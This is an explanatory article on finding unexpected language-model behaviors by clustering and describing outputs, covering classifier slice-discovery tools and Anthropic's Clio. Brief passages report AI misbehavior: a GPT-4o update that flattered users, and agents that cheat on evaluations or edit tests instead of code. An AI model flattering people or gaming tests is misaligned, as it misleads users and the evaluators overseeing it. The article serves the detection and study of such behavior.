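# Finding unexpected behaviors of language models by clustering and describing their outputs

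## What the methods look for and how their parts fit together

Clustering and describing outputs is a way to find out what a language model does without deciding beforehand what to look for. An analyst collects a large number of the model's replies and uses software to group similar ones or compare them with another model's replies. A language model then describes what each group contains or how the two sets differ. The result is a list of behavior categories, such as "offers a table" or "edits the test instead of the code". Analysts hope the list will include some behaviors that nobody would have thought to look for.

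### What a planned test leaves out

Most testing instead uses evaluations, which are sets of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. An evaluation's author has to choose the rule before seeing any outputs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's system for analyzing conversations with its assistant Claude, write that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) "can only test for issues we think to look for".

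In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before launch generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update within days.

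In the other episode, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the habit did not show up as a falling evaluation score. OpenAI began looking into the model's verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. The word was easy to count once someone had thought of it, and the count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch.

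People noticed both problems by reading, but a full-time reader would need about eight years to get through a million conversations at one minute each. Transcripts of AI agents take far longer than a minute to read. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Transluce, a research organization that builds software for examining agent transcripts, notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises, and that many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

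Searching for telltale words is quick but can miss behavior described in other words. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched agent transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals, and missed clear refusals that used different words. A language model can read the transcripts instead, which makes it possible to review more of them, but people still have to foresee what it should look for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used reviewer models to find agents that cheat on evaluations because it could not review every transcript by hand. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models' instructions listed known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples, and included an "other" category for the rest. Dubois and colleagues also recommend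 an "other" category to find new patterns. This category lets a reviewer model report unforeseen kinds of cheating, but a model instructed to look for cheating is not being asked to report unrelated behavior, such as mentions of goblins.

### Five steps

The methods that do leave the question open have much the same skeleton.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | A set of prompts, or a sample of real conversations | Texts, each with a label for its origin |
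| Represent | Each text | A list of numbers, often by way of a short summary |
| Group or compare | The numbers and the labels | Groups of similar texts, or places where one collection outweighs the other |
| Describe | Sample texts from each group or each collection | A sentence in plain language for each group or difference |
| Check | The sentences, and texts that played no part in writing them | A count or score for each sentence, and a decision to keep or drop it |

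Published systems reorder some of these steps and repeat others. A small invented example can show what each step does. Suppose a developer has an older and a newer version of an assistant and wants to know what has changed.

**Collect.** The developer writes six questions and asks both versions each one, which yields twelve replies. The six questions form a prompt bank, a fixed set of prompts given to every model being compared.

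| Question about | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. | Great question! Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. |
| Oil for frying | Sunflower oil. It stands high heat. | *A table of four oils and their smoke points* |
| Lisbon in May | Do you care more about sun or about small crowds? | Lovely choice! May is warm and not yet crowded. |
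| Paris to Milan | Take the train. It arrives in the center. | *A table of train and plane by price and time* |
| A slow laptop | How old is it, and when did this start? | Good thinking to ask! Restart it and close unused programs. |
| Photo file formats | *A table of three formats and their uses* | *A table of three formats and their sizes* |

Since both versions answered the same questions, a difference between the columns cannot come from the questions. It can still come from chance, because a model often answers the same question differently on a second try. The prompt bank also limits which differences the methods can find. None of the six questions concerns money, so the methods would miss a change in how the assistant gives financial advice. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that no method that works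 from outputs can find a difference that does not appear in them.

**Represent.** Software needs a measure of how similar two replies are, and embeddings provide one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model that places texts it treats as similar close together. One can picture the twelve replies as points on a map, although a real embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two.

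The clusters depend on what counts as similar. The two replies about eggs share nearly all their words, so an embedding of the raw text will probably place them side by side, even though only one opens with a compliment. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe the same problem with coding agents, whose raw actions can cluster by software project rather than by what the agent was trying to do. They therefore have a language model summarize each action without project-specific names, and they embed the summary. Tamkin and colleagues embed a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Kempf and colleagues go further and embed only the differences between replies, which a language model lists for each pair. For the egg question, the list would say "opens with a compliment" and would not mention eggs.

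**Group or compare.** A cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings lie close together. Many systems find clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides the embeddings into a number of groups chosen by the user. That number sets the granularity, meaning how finely the method divides the data. The developer can sort twelve replies by hand.

Sorted by topic, they make three groups of four: cooking, travel and computers. Each group holds two replies from the older version and two from the newer one, and the versions look identical. They have to, because every question contributed one reply from each. Sorted by behavior, the same replies look like this:

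| Behavior category | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 3 | 0 |
| Asks a question back | 2 | 0 |
| Offers a table | 1 | 3 |
| Opens with a compliment | 0 | 3 |

Now the versions hardly resemble each other. Both sortings are valid, and the replies could also be sorted by length or by whether they make a firm recommendation. Sorting by behavior also involves choosing whether a reply can belong to more than one group. A reply that opened with a compliment and then included a table would belong in two rows of the behavior table, but k-means puts every item in exactly one cluster.

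Topic groups can still be a useful step toward a comparison. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) cluster the prompts, then look for differences between the two models within each cluster. In the miniature, that would mean comparing the versions separately on cooking, travel and computers. This could reveal a change that affects only one subject, which a single comparison over all the replies might obscure.

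**Describe.** The describer is the language model that writes the names and descriptions. It receives examples from a cluster, or from both sides of a comparison, and returns a sentence. For the three replies in the bottom row, it might write "opens with a compliment", "sounds enthusiastic" or "flatters the user". All three descriptions fit these replies but may not all fit the next one. A reply that begins "Gladly!", for example, is enthusiastic but contains no compliment. In a comparison, the sentence is a hypothesis, a claim that some property is more common in one set of texts than in the other, such as "The newer version opens with a compliment more often". A list of hypotheses about how two models' outputs differ is a behavioral diff.

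**Check.** Three compliments against none is weak evidence that the two versions differ. If the version made no difference, and a coin toss decided which of the two replies to each of those three questions got the compliment, the newer version would get all three one time in eight. The chance of finding some difference this large by luck is higher still, because the developer chose to count compliments after reading the same replies, and could just as easily have noticed exclamation marks.

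For this reason, a careful analyst sets aside some data, called held-out data, and uses it only to test the hypotheses. Pope and colleagues split their data by prompt, so the replies to any one prompt are either all held out or all used to form hypotheses. Replies to the same prompt are often nearly identical, and testing a hypothesis on a near copy of the text it came from would prove little.

A language model, called the judge, tests each hypothesis by deciding whether a text has a stated property. Kempf and colleagues give the judge a hypothesis, a prompt and two replies, and the judge picks the reply that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. They don't indicate which model is expected to fit better, and they shuffle the order of the replies in case the judge tends to pick whichever comes first. Our developer would write several dozen new questions, collect both versions' replies, and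 count how often the judge picked the newer version's reply as the better fit for the hypothesis about compliments. An analyst who tests many hypotheses has to correct for the false ones that pass by luck.

### Three tasks

The same parts serve three purposes, and what counts as a good grouping depends on the purpose.

Summarizing one collection means describing what is in it and how much of each thing there is. Clio, the standard example, groups a large sample of conversations by an attribute such as the user's task, names each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that a person can browse. The reader can spot a problem only from a group's size or from something they happen to notice. A summary of the newer version's six replies alone would show the developer that half open with compliments and half consist of tables, but not that the compliments began with the update.

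Comparing two collections answers that question because it leaves out whatever they share. The collections may come from successive versions of a model, from rival companies' models, or from one agent working on two sets of tasks. The comparison also misses faults that the collections share. If both versions had given dangerous advice about frying oil, the comparison would not have shown it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool's signal weakens when a misbehavior is equally common in every group.

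Finding where a system errs also requires marking each output as right or wrong. Researchers first worked on this task with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs. These researchers look for a slice, a subset of inputs that share a property and on which the classifier errs unusually often. An overall score doesn't show where errors are concentrated. AISI makes a similar complaint about the pass rates of agents, which show how often agents fail but not why. If somebody marked the twelve replies and found the mistakes concentrated in the questions about Lisbon and Milan, the slice would be "travel questions". The topic grouping, which didn't help tell the versions apart, would then be the one to use.

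"Unexpected" can mean several things. It can mean that nobody had written a test for the behavior, which was true of both the flattery and the goblins, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had no such warning about goblins. It can also mean that the developers did not intend the behavior, or that an informed reader finds it surprising. Kempf and colleagues try to measure something close to surprise by having language models rate how novel and how consequential each hypothesis would be if true. An unexpected behavior is not necessarily bad. An agent that stands out from others may simply tend to look for bugs in a different way, and Zhong and colleagues leave a person to judge whether such a difference is bad. In the most demanding sense, a behavior is unexpected only if the describer could not have guessed it before seeing any replies. The describer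 may have been trained on a lot of writing about chatbots, so it might already list "opens with a compliment" and "offers a table" as likely habits of a new assistant.

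## Finding groups of errors in classifiers before language models

Slices are easier to find for a classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier's test data include the right answers and we only have to find a pattern among the errors. Between 2018 and 2022, several teams built tools that search for such patterns, and one tool also names the slices it finds. A later study tested whether people who look at these slices form correct beliefs about the classifier.

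### What an average hides

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs with 95% accuracy, but gets only half of the 400 night scenes right. It makes 200 errors on night scenes and 300 on the other 9,600 photographs, where its accuracy is 96.9%. Night scenes are therefore 4% of the data but 40% of the errors. The overall score doesn't reveal this, because a classifier whose 500 errors were spread evenly would also score 95%. Even if this classifier got every night scene wrong, it would still score 93%.

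Such a slice can be dangerous in medicine. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes classifiers that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the presence of chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often err on patients without a drain, some of whom may have a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed yet.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal definition. A subset of the data is an error slice if

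average loss in the slice > average loss over all the data + ε

where the loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is, and ε is a margin. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the night scenes have an average loss of 0.5 against 0.05 overall, and they qualify for any margin below 0.45. The definition also asks for the slice to be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Without that requirement the 500 errors by themselves would be the perfect slice, with an average loss of 1 and no common feature for anyone to act on. The search also needs data on which the classifier did not train, since a modern classifier gets nearly all of its training data right.

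### Searching through recorded attributes

If each record lists attributes such as age, sex and occupation, a program can try combinations of them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues built a tool called Slice Finder that does this (*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, 2018). A slice is a short list of conditions, such as "country is Germany and sex is male". Numbers such as age are grouped into ranges.

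The search begins with slices that have a single condition. Slice Finder compares the losses inside each slice with the losses in the rest of the data, and computes an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the averages of the two sets of losses differ by about one standard deviation. If the effect size exceeds a threshold chosen by the user, the program runs a statistical test (Welch's t-test) to check whether chance could explain the difference. If a slice passes both checks, the program adds it to the list and does not divide it further. If a slice fails either check, the program adds another condition to it and tries again. The list therefore tends to contain large groups with short descriptions.

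Slice Finder may run thousands of tests, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each one. Chung and colleagues point out that eight tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice Finder therefore works with a budget for false alarms. Each test uses up some of it, and each slice that passes adds some back. This suits a search where the number of tests isn't known in advance.

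One of their examples is a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Married people, who made up almost half of the 30,000 records, were one of the worst slices, with an effect size of 0.58. Another slice contained the 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 and had an effect size of 0.87. An analyst might have thought to test married people separately, but hardly anyone would have thought to test people with that exact capital gain.

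Chung and colleagues also tried k-means clustering on the same records. The average effect size of the clusters was around zero, and sometimes negative. The clustering ignored the classifier's errors, so grouping similar people together did not group the errors together. The clusters were also hard to describe, whereas a slice is described by the conditions that define it. But slices can only be defined this way if somebody has recorded the attributes, and photographs of faces don't come labeled with attributes such as "seen from the side".

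### Searching the embedding space

Photographs and free text do have embeddings, and a program can search these for regions with many errors. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the classifier itself, using the numbers in its last internal layer before the answer. Their method moves a sphere (the spotlight) through this space to the place where the average loss inside it is highest. Each example i gets a weight

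kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖zᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where zᵢ is the example's embedding, μ is the center of the spotlight, and τ sets how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the center and falls to 0 at the edge. The program then adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ kᵢ, on the condition that the weights add up to at least a minimum size S.

Without a minimum size, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst prediction. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They saw no common theme in the smallest spotlights, and the largest included too much. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data, so the size of the groups depended on human judgment about what looked like a theme. After finding one region, the program discounts the losses there and searches again.

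For a classifier that guesses gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no access to labels for race or age. For a classifier that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the researchers struggled to see patterns by reading the reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight. The first spotlight's list began with "que", "est" and "como". The classifier had been trained only on English and consistently labeled Spanish reviews negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would instead have put those whose star rating contradicted their text at the top. These were mostly errors in the data, not in the classifier.

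A person still has to work out what the examples in a region have in common. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognized two groups, images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but couldn't interpret the rest because they had no training in radiology. They also warn about relying on the classifier's own embedding. If a bird classifier has learned to recognize water and land instead of birds, its embedding will mostly reflect the background, and no region of it will separate one kind of bird from another.

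### Domino: clustering the errors and naming the clusters

Domino, the tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes its embeddings from a separate model. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts and embeds both in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". This makes it possible to cluster images and then look up words near each cluster.

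The clusters have to gather errors as well as similar images. One could append the loss to each embedding as an extra number, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the hundreds of other numbers drown it out. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from a set of overlapping clusters and looks for the clusters that make the data most probable. Each cluster has to account for the embedding, the right label and the classifier's prediction together. The quantity that Domino maximizes is

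L(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | One example; the outer sum runs over all of them |
| Sⱼ | Membership of cluster j; the inner sum runs over 25 clusters, and P(Sⱼ) is the cluster's share of the data |
| zᵢ | The example's embedding; each cluster has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings with its own center and spread |
| yᵢ | The right label; each cluster has its own probability for every label |
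| ŷᵢ | The classifier's prediction; each cluster has its own probability for every prediction |
| γ | The weight of labels and predictions relative to the embedding; 10 in the experiments |
| φ | Everything the program adjusts: the clusters' shares, centers, spreads and probabilities |

An example fits a cluster well if it lies near the cluster's center and has the label and prediction that are common there. If γ were 0, Domino would ignore labels and predictions and cluster by similarity alone. A high γ gives clusters with one kind of error, but the examples in them may not share a subject. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the clusters look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors.

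Most of the 25 clusters will contain few errors, so Domino returns those where the distributions of labels and predictions differ most. For example, a bird detector might mistake empty skies for birds. In a cluster of empty skies, the label might be "no bird" for every image and the prediction "bird" for 80% of them. The two distributions then differ by 0.8 on each label, so the cluster scores 1.6 and ranks high. A cluster with equal numbers of false alarms and missed birds would score 0, even if every prediction is wrong, because the labels and predictions contain the same number of birds. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting from clusters that each hold mostly one combination of label and prediction.

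To name a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in it. The difference reflects how these images differ from others of their class. Domino then returns the phrase from a list whose embedding best matches this difference. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the list consisted of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia, each in the form "a photo of ...". For portraits of celebrities, the researchers wrote thirty templates and had BERT, an early language model, fill in the blanks. For X-rays, they used physicians' reports.

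Whoever compiles the list of phrases therefore decides beforehand which names Domino can give. If a classifier fails on cars seen through a wet windshield and no phrase covers this, Domino still returns the closest match, which might be "rain". One advantage of the restriction is that anyone can read the list to see what Domino could not have named, whereas there is no such list for a language model that writes descriptions freely.

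### How often Domino found planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They prepared 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one known slice. In some cases they made a subclass rare, at only 1% to 10% of its class. In others they selected the data so that the label correlated with an unrelated attribute, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains. In the rest they mislabeled 1% to 30% of one subclass. They kept a case only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice.

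Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of name was right or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabeled ones. The right name was among its first ten choices for roughly half of the slices. These are respectable results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the planted slices came from categories and attributes that already had names in the datasets, which made naming them easier.

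The miss rate of almost two-thirds needs some qualification, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the benchmark counts it as a failure if Domino finds one of those instead. The researchers therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors were random everywhere outside the planted slice. With CLIP, 57% of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice belonged to the planted one, 9 points more than with BiT, an embedding model that learned from images alone. For recordings of brain waves, the share was 70% with an embedding shared with neurologists' reports and 53% with one that used no text.

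Embedding images together with text helped less with real classifiers. On photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own last layer, the embedding that the Spotlight method uses, by nearly 15 points. The classifier's own embedding came closer on correlated slices, which makes sense because a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them somehow. On those slices, simply sorting the images by correct label and prediction, without any embedding, sometimes beat Domino's clustering.

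### What people conclude from a slice

Errors in a group can share a subject even if that subject is not a weakness of the classifier. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that hunts for errors may return only the other 10%. The user then sees only mislabeled photographs and concludes that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

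To measure how often tools return false slices, Plumb and colleagues generated images of colored shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares, deliberately mislabeling one to three kinds of image. They checked that the classifiers were almost always wrong on the mislabeled kinds and about 99% accurate on all other images. This gave them a complete list of each classifier's weaknesses, so they could count any slice outside the list as a false discovery. They also introduced a tool, PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's embedding of each image to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the images. They report that PlaneSpot matched existing tools and in many cases beat them.

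Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, had people read the slices, which neither benchmark had done. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and showed each one 12 slices from a classifier that detects objects in everyday photographs. Some slices came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the classifier's errors, used as a baseline. The students saw 20 images per slice, with the errors marked in red, and did not know which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described the kind of image on which the classifier does badly.

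The researchers then checked the descriptions on other images. They used CLIP to find images that might match each description, confirmed the matches by hand, and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

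| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| The same, over three ways of choosing images for the check | 20–48% | 41–67% | 53–89% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly did better than the baseline of random errors. PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline was too small to rule out chance, although it had done very well on the synthetic images. The three ranked in the same order however the researchers chose the images for the check, but the percentages changed a lot. Domino's 73% is therefore better evidence that it beats the baseline than that about three in four of its slices can be trusted.

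More troubling for anyone who describes clusters, a description can fit its cluster perfectly and still be wrong about the classifier. The students found the slices from both tools easier to describe, and their descriptions fitted more of the images in them. But how many images a description fitted had almost no relation to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect the zebra problem, in which tools built to return errors pick the failures out of a group on which the classifier does well.

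People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. One student wanted to retrieve more images to check a description, and Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that do this, searching first for images that contradict the description. The study was small, and its participants were students looking at familiar objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more.

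### What carried over to language models

Newer tools use a language model instead of the fixed phrase list. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for slices in the errors of object detectors, which mark where things are in an image. A language model suggests ways a detector might fail, and the program combines these with descriptions of regions in the actual images, then uses a statistical check to find which suggestions hold. Slice names no longer have to come from a list, but the slices the program considers now depend partly on which failures the language model suggests.

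It has also remained hard to decide which groups deserve attention. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent the wrong predictions are and how tightly the examples cluster, with a penalty for very small slices. Johnson's students judged coherence by eye instead, but their results are a reason to test even a very tightly clustered slice on new data. *HiBug2* (2025), which defines slices by combinations of tags such as "color: white" and "pose: sitting", adds that different slices can share a fault. In a small experiment, fixing one slice also improved accuracy on other slices that shared a tag with it.

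Testing tools on planted weaknesses, checking findings on fresh data and correcting for multiple tests all work for text too. But every tool in this area requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Slice Finder and the Spotlight method need a loss for each example, and Domino needs the correct label. An open-ended question, such as what Lisbon is like in May, has many good answers and no answer key for scoring a reply.

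The older methods still apply when a language model is used as a classifier. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one demographic group. Their program chooses which errors to show a human annotator, who confirms whether they belong to the same slice. On several slices, it needed only 2% to 10% of the available membership labels to reach competitive accuracy. People had defined these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that the program can recover known groups with few labels but gives little evidence that it can find unforeseen ones.

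For open-ended replies, a developer could have a judge score each one and then look for slices with low scores. Some of those slices would reflect the judge's mistakes, much as most of the Amazon reviews with the highest losses had the wrong star rating. A developer could also compare models instead of grading their answers. Chung and colleagues had already noted that Slice Finder can compare two classifiers by subtracting their losses on each example. Free text has no such losses, but a developer can count each model's replies in a group without needing right answers.

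## Grouping and summarizing real conversations at scale

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations and counts how many fall in each group, without an answer key or a predefined list of groups. Tamkin and colleagues described the system in December 2024, and Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic built it mainly to learn what users do with Claude. Whether it can also show what Claude does depends on the question the analyst has it answer about each conversation.

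### From a conversation to a named cluster

Clio begins by extracting facets, attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or the user's task. An ordinary program can count the turns. For open-ended facets, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences. Clio supplies the opening words of each answer so the summaries all have the same form.

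The clustering works from these summaries, so it can't recover anything they leave out. Suppose a ChatGPT user asked for help choosing a camera, and the reply compared a cheap lens to a goblin. A summary of the user's request would mention only the camera, so a facet about requests could not reveal the model's habit of mentioning goblins, however common it became. A facet about the assistant's writing style might reveal it, and it is easier to think of asking about style than about goblins.

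Another model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations form a continuum instead of separate clumps. Some boundaries are arbitrary, so a student's request to fix a program for a class could be grouped with either coding questions or homework. The number of clusters depends on the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact numbers, because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming a cluster of their own.

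The describer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, with instructions to distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. Without the outside summaries for contrast, it might give the name "Help with homework" to both a cluster of algebra exercises and a neighboring cluster of chemistry exercises.

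Thousands of names are still too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions and groups them into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates across neighborhoods, and assigns every cluster to a parent category. It then renames each parent to fit the clusters that ended up in it. Clio repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. The target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at every level:

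nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here nₗ is the number of categories at level l, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Tamkin and colleagues show the result for several conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with OpenAI's models. Two of them took these paths:

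| | A philosophy question | A programming question |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked | Which everyday concepts are real in one philosophical sense but not in another | How to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a model |
| Base level | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation |
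| Middle level | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models |
| Top level | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |

At the top level, both conversations belong to a cluster whose name would fit almost anything people ask an assistant, so an analyst looking for something unexpected has to examine the lower-level clusters. Clio helps by displaying the clusters on a map, which the analyst can color by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused.

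Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, of which $45 paid for the summaries.

### Tests with known topics

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps separately by hand. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and Anthropic's existing tools had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. The main failures were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. In a review of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in the cluster Clio had assigned them to.

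To test the whole system, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations whose topics they already knew. They listed 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide these into subtopics, write users' messages in 15 languages and continue the conversations. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the topics. It then received the list of 20 topics and assigned each cluster to the best match. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

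Clio's accuracy was 84% on a second set of 19,488 synthetic conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such material explains part of the drop, because it made the synthetic conversations worse and affected how Clio handled them. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts clusters into a given list of topics. When Clio generated the top-level categories itself, most were sensible, but it placed a significant share of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That name is technically correct, but someone looking for political questions would probably not open the category.

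A test like this can't show what happens to categories that nobody planted. Each planted topic made up about a twentieth of the data, or nearly a thousand conversations, so the test provides little evidence about rare behavior. People chose the topics, and Claude wrote the conversations that it then summarized and named. The data was therefore unlikely to include patterns that Claude can't readily describe.

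The planted categories were also subjects of conversation, so recovering them does not show that clusters would form around a behavior the assistant shows across many subjects, such as flattering the user. A more relevant test would be to scatter a few dozen flattering replies among conversations on all 20 topics and check whether any cluster name mentioned flattery. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for facets that judge the model's behavior or the user's emotions, because Anthropic had validated only facets about the topic.

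### Familiar uses and surprises

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on one million conversations that free and Pro users had on Claude.ai during a week in October 2024. Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of them, and writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. These percentages are useful for understanding how people use AI, but an informed reader could have listed the categories without clustering.

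Some of the smaller clusters were harder to predict, such as requests for Claude to interpret dreams, run tabletop role-playing games or model traffic flow. In a separate sample of 2.3 million conversations, elder care and aging populations came up more often than usual in Japanese and Chinese conversations. Someone listing topics beforehand might well have missed these, but they provide information about Claude's users and very little about Claude.

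The misuse cases are better evidence that clustering can reveal what a reader of single conversations would miss. One large cluster contained requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and to others reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these schemes used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

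Clio's record of finding wholly unforeseen harms is less clear. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of its use. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped staff refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't name any new harm that the clusters revealed. Anthropic also monitored conversations about the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

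Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. This resembles the search for slices, except that there were no correct labels to compare against, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, and the researchers could look for classifier errors in the clusters where they disagreed.

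The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so many personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

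The Dungeons & Dragons errors are probably the paper's best example of an unexpected finding, since it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for a paladin's armor and hit points. The method treats Claude's ratings as correct, and they agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). But if Claude and the classifiers miss the same kind of harm, both scores will be low and the cluster will not stand out. All these findings are also self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them against the conversations.

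### What privacy removes

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the analysts see only the clusters. Four measures are meant to keep private information out of them:

- The model that summarizes a conversation has instructions to omit names, other proper nouns and identifying details.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
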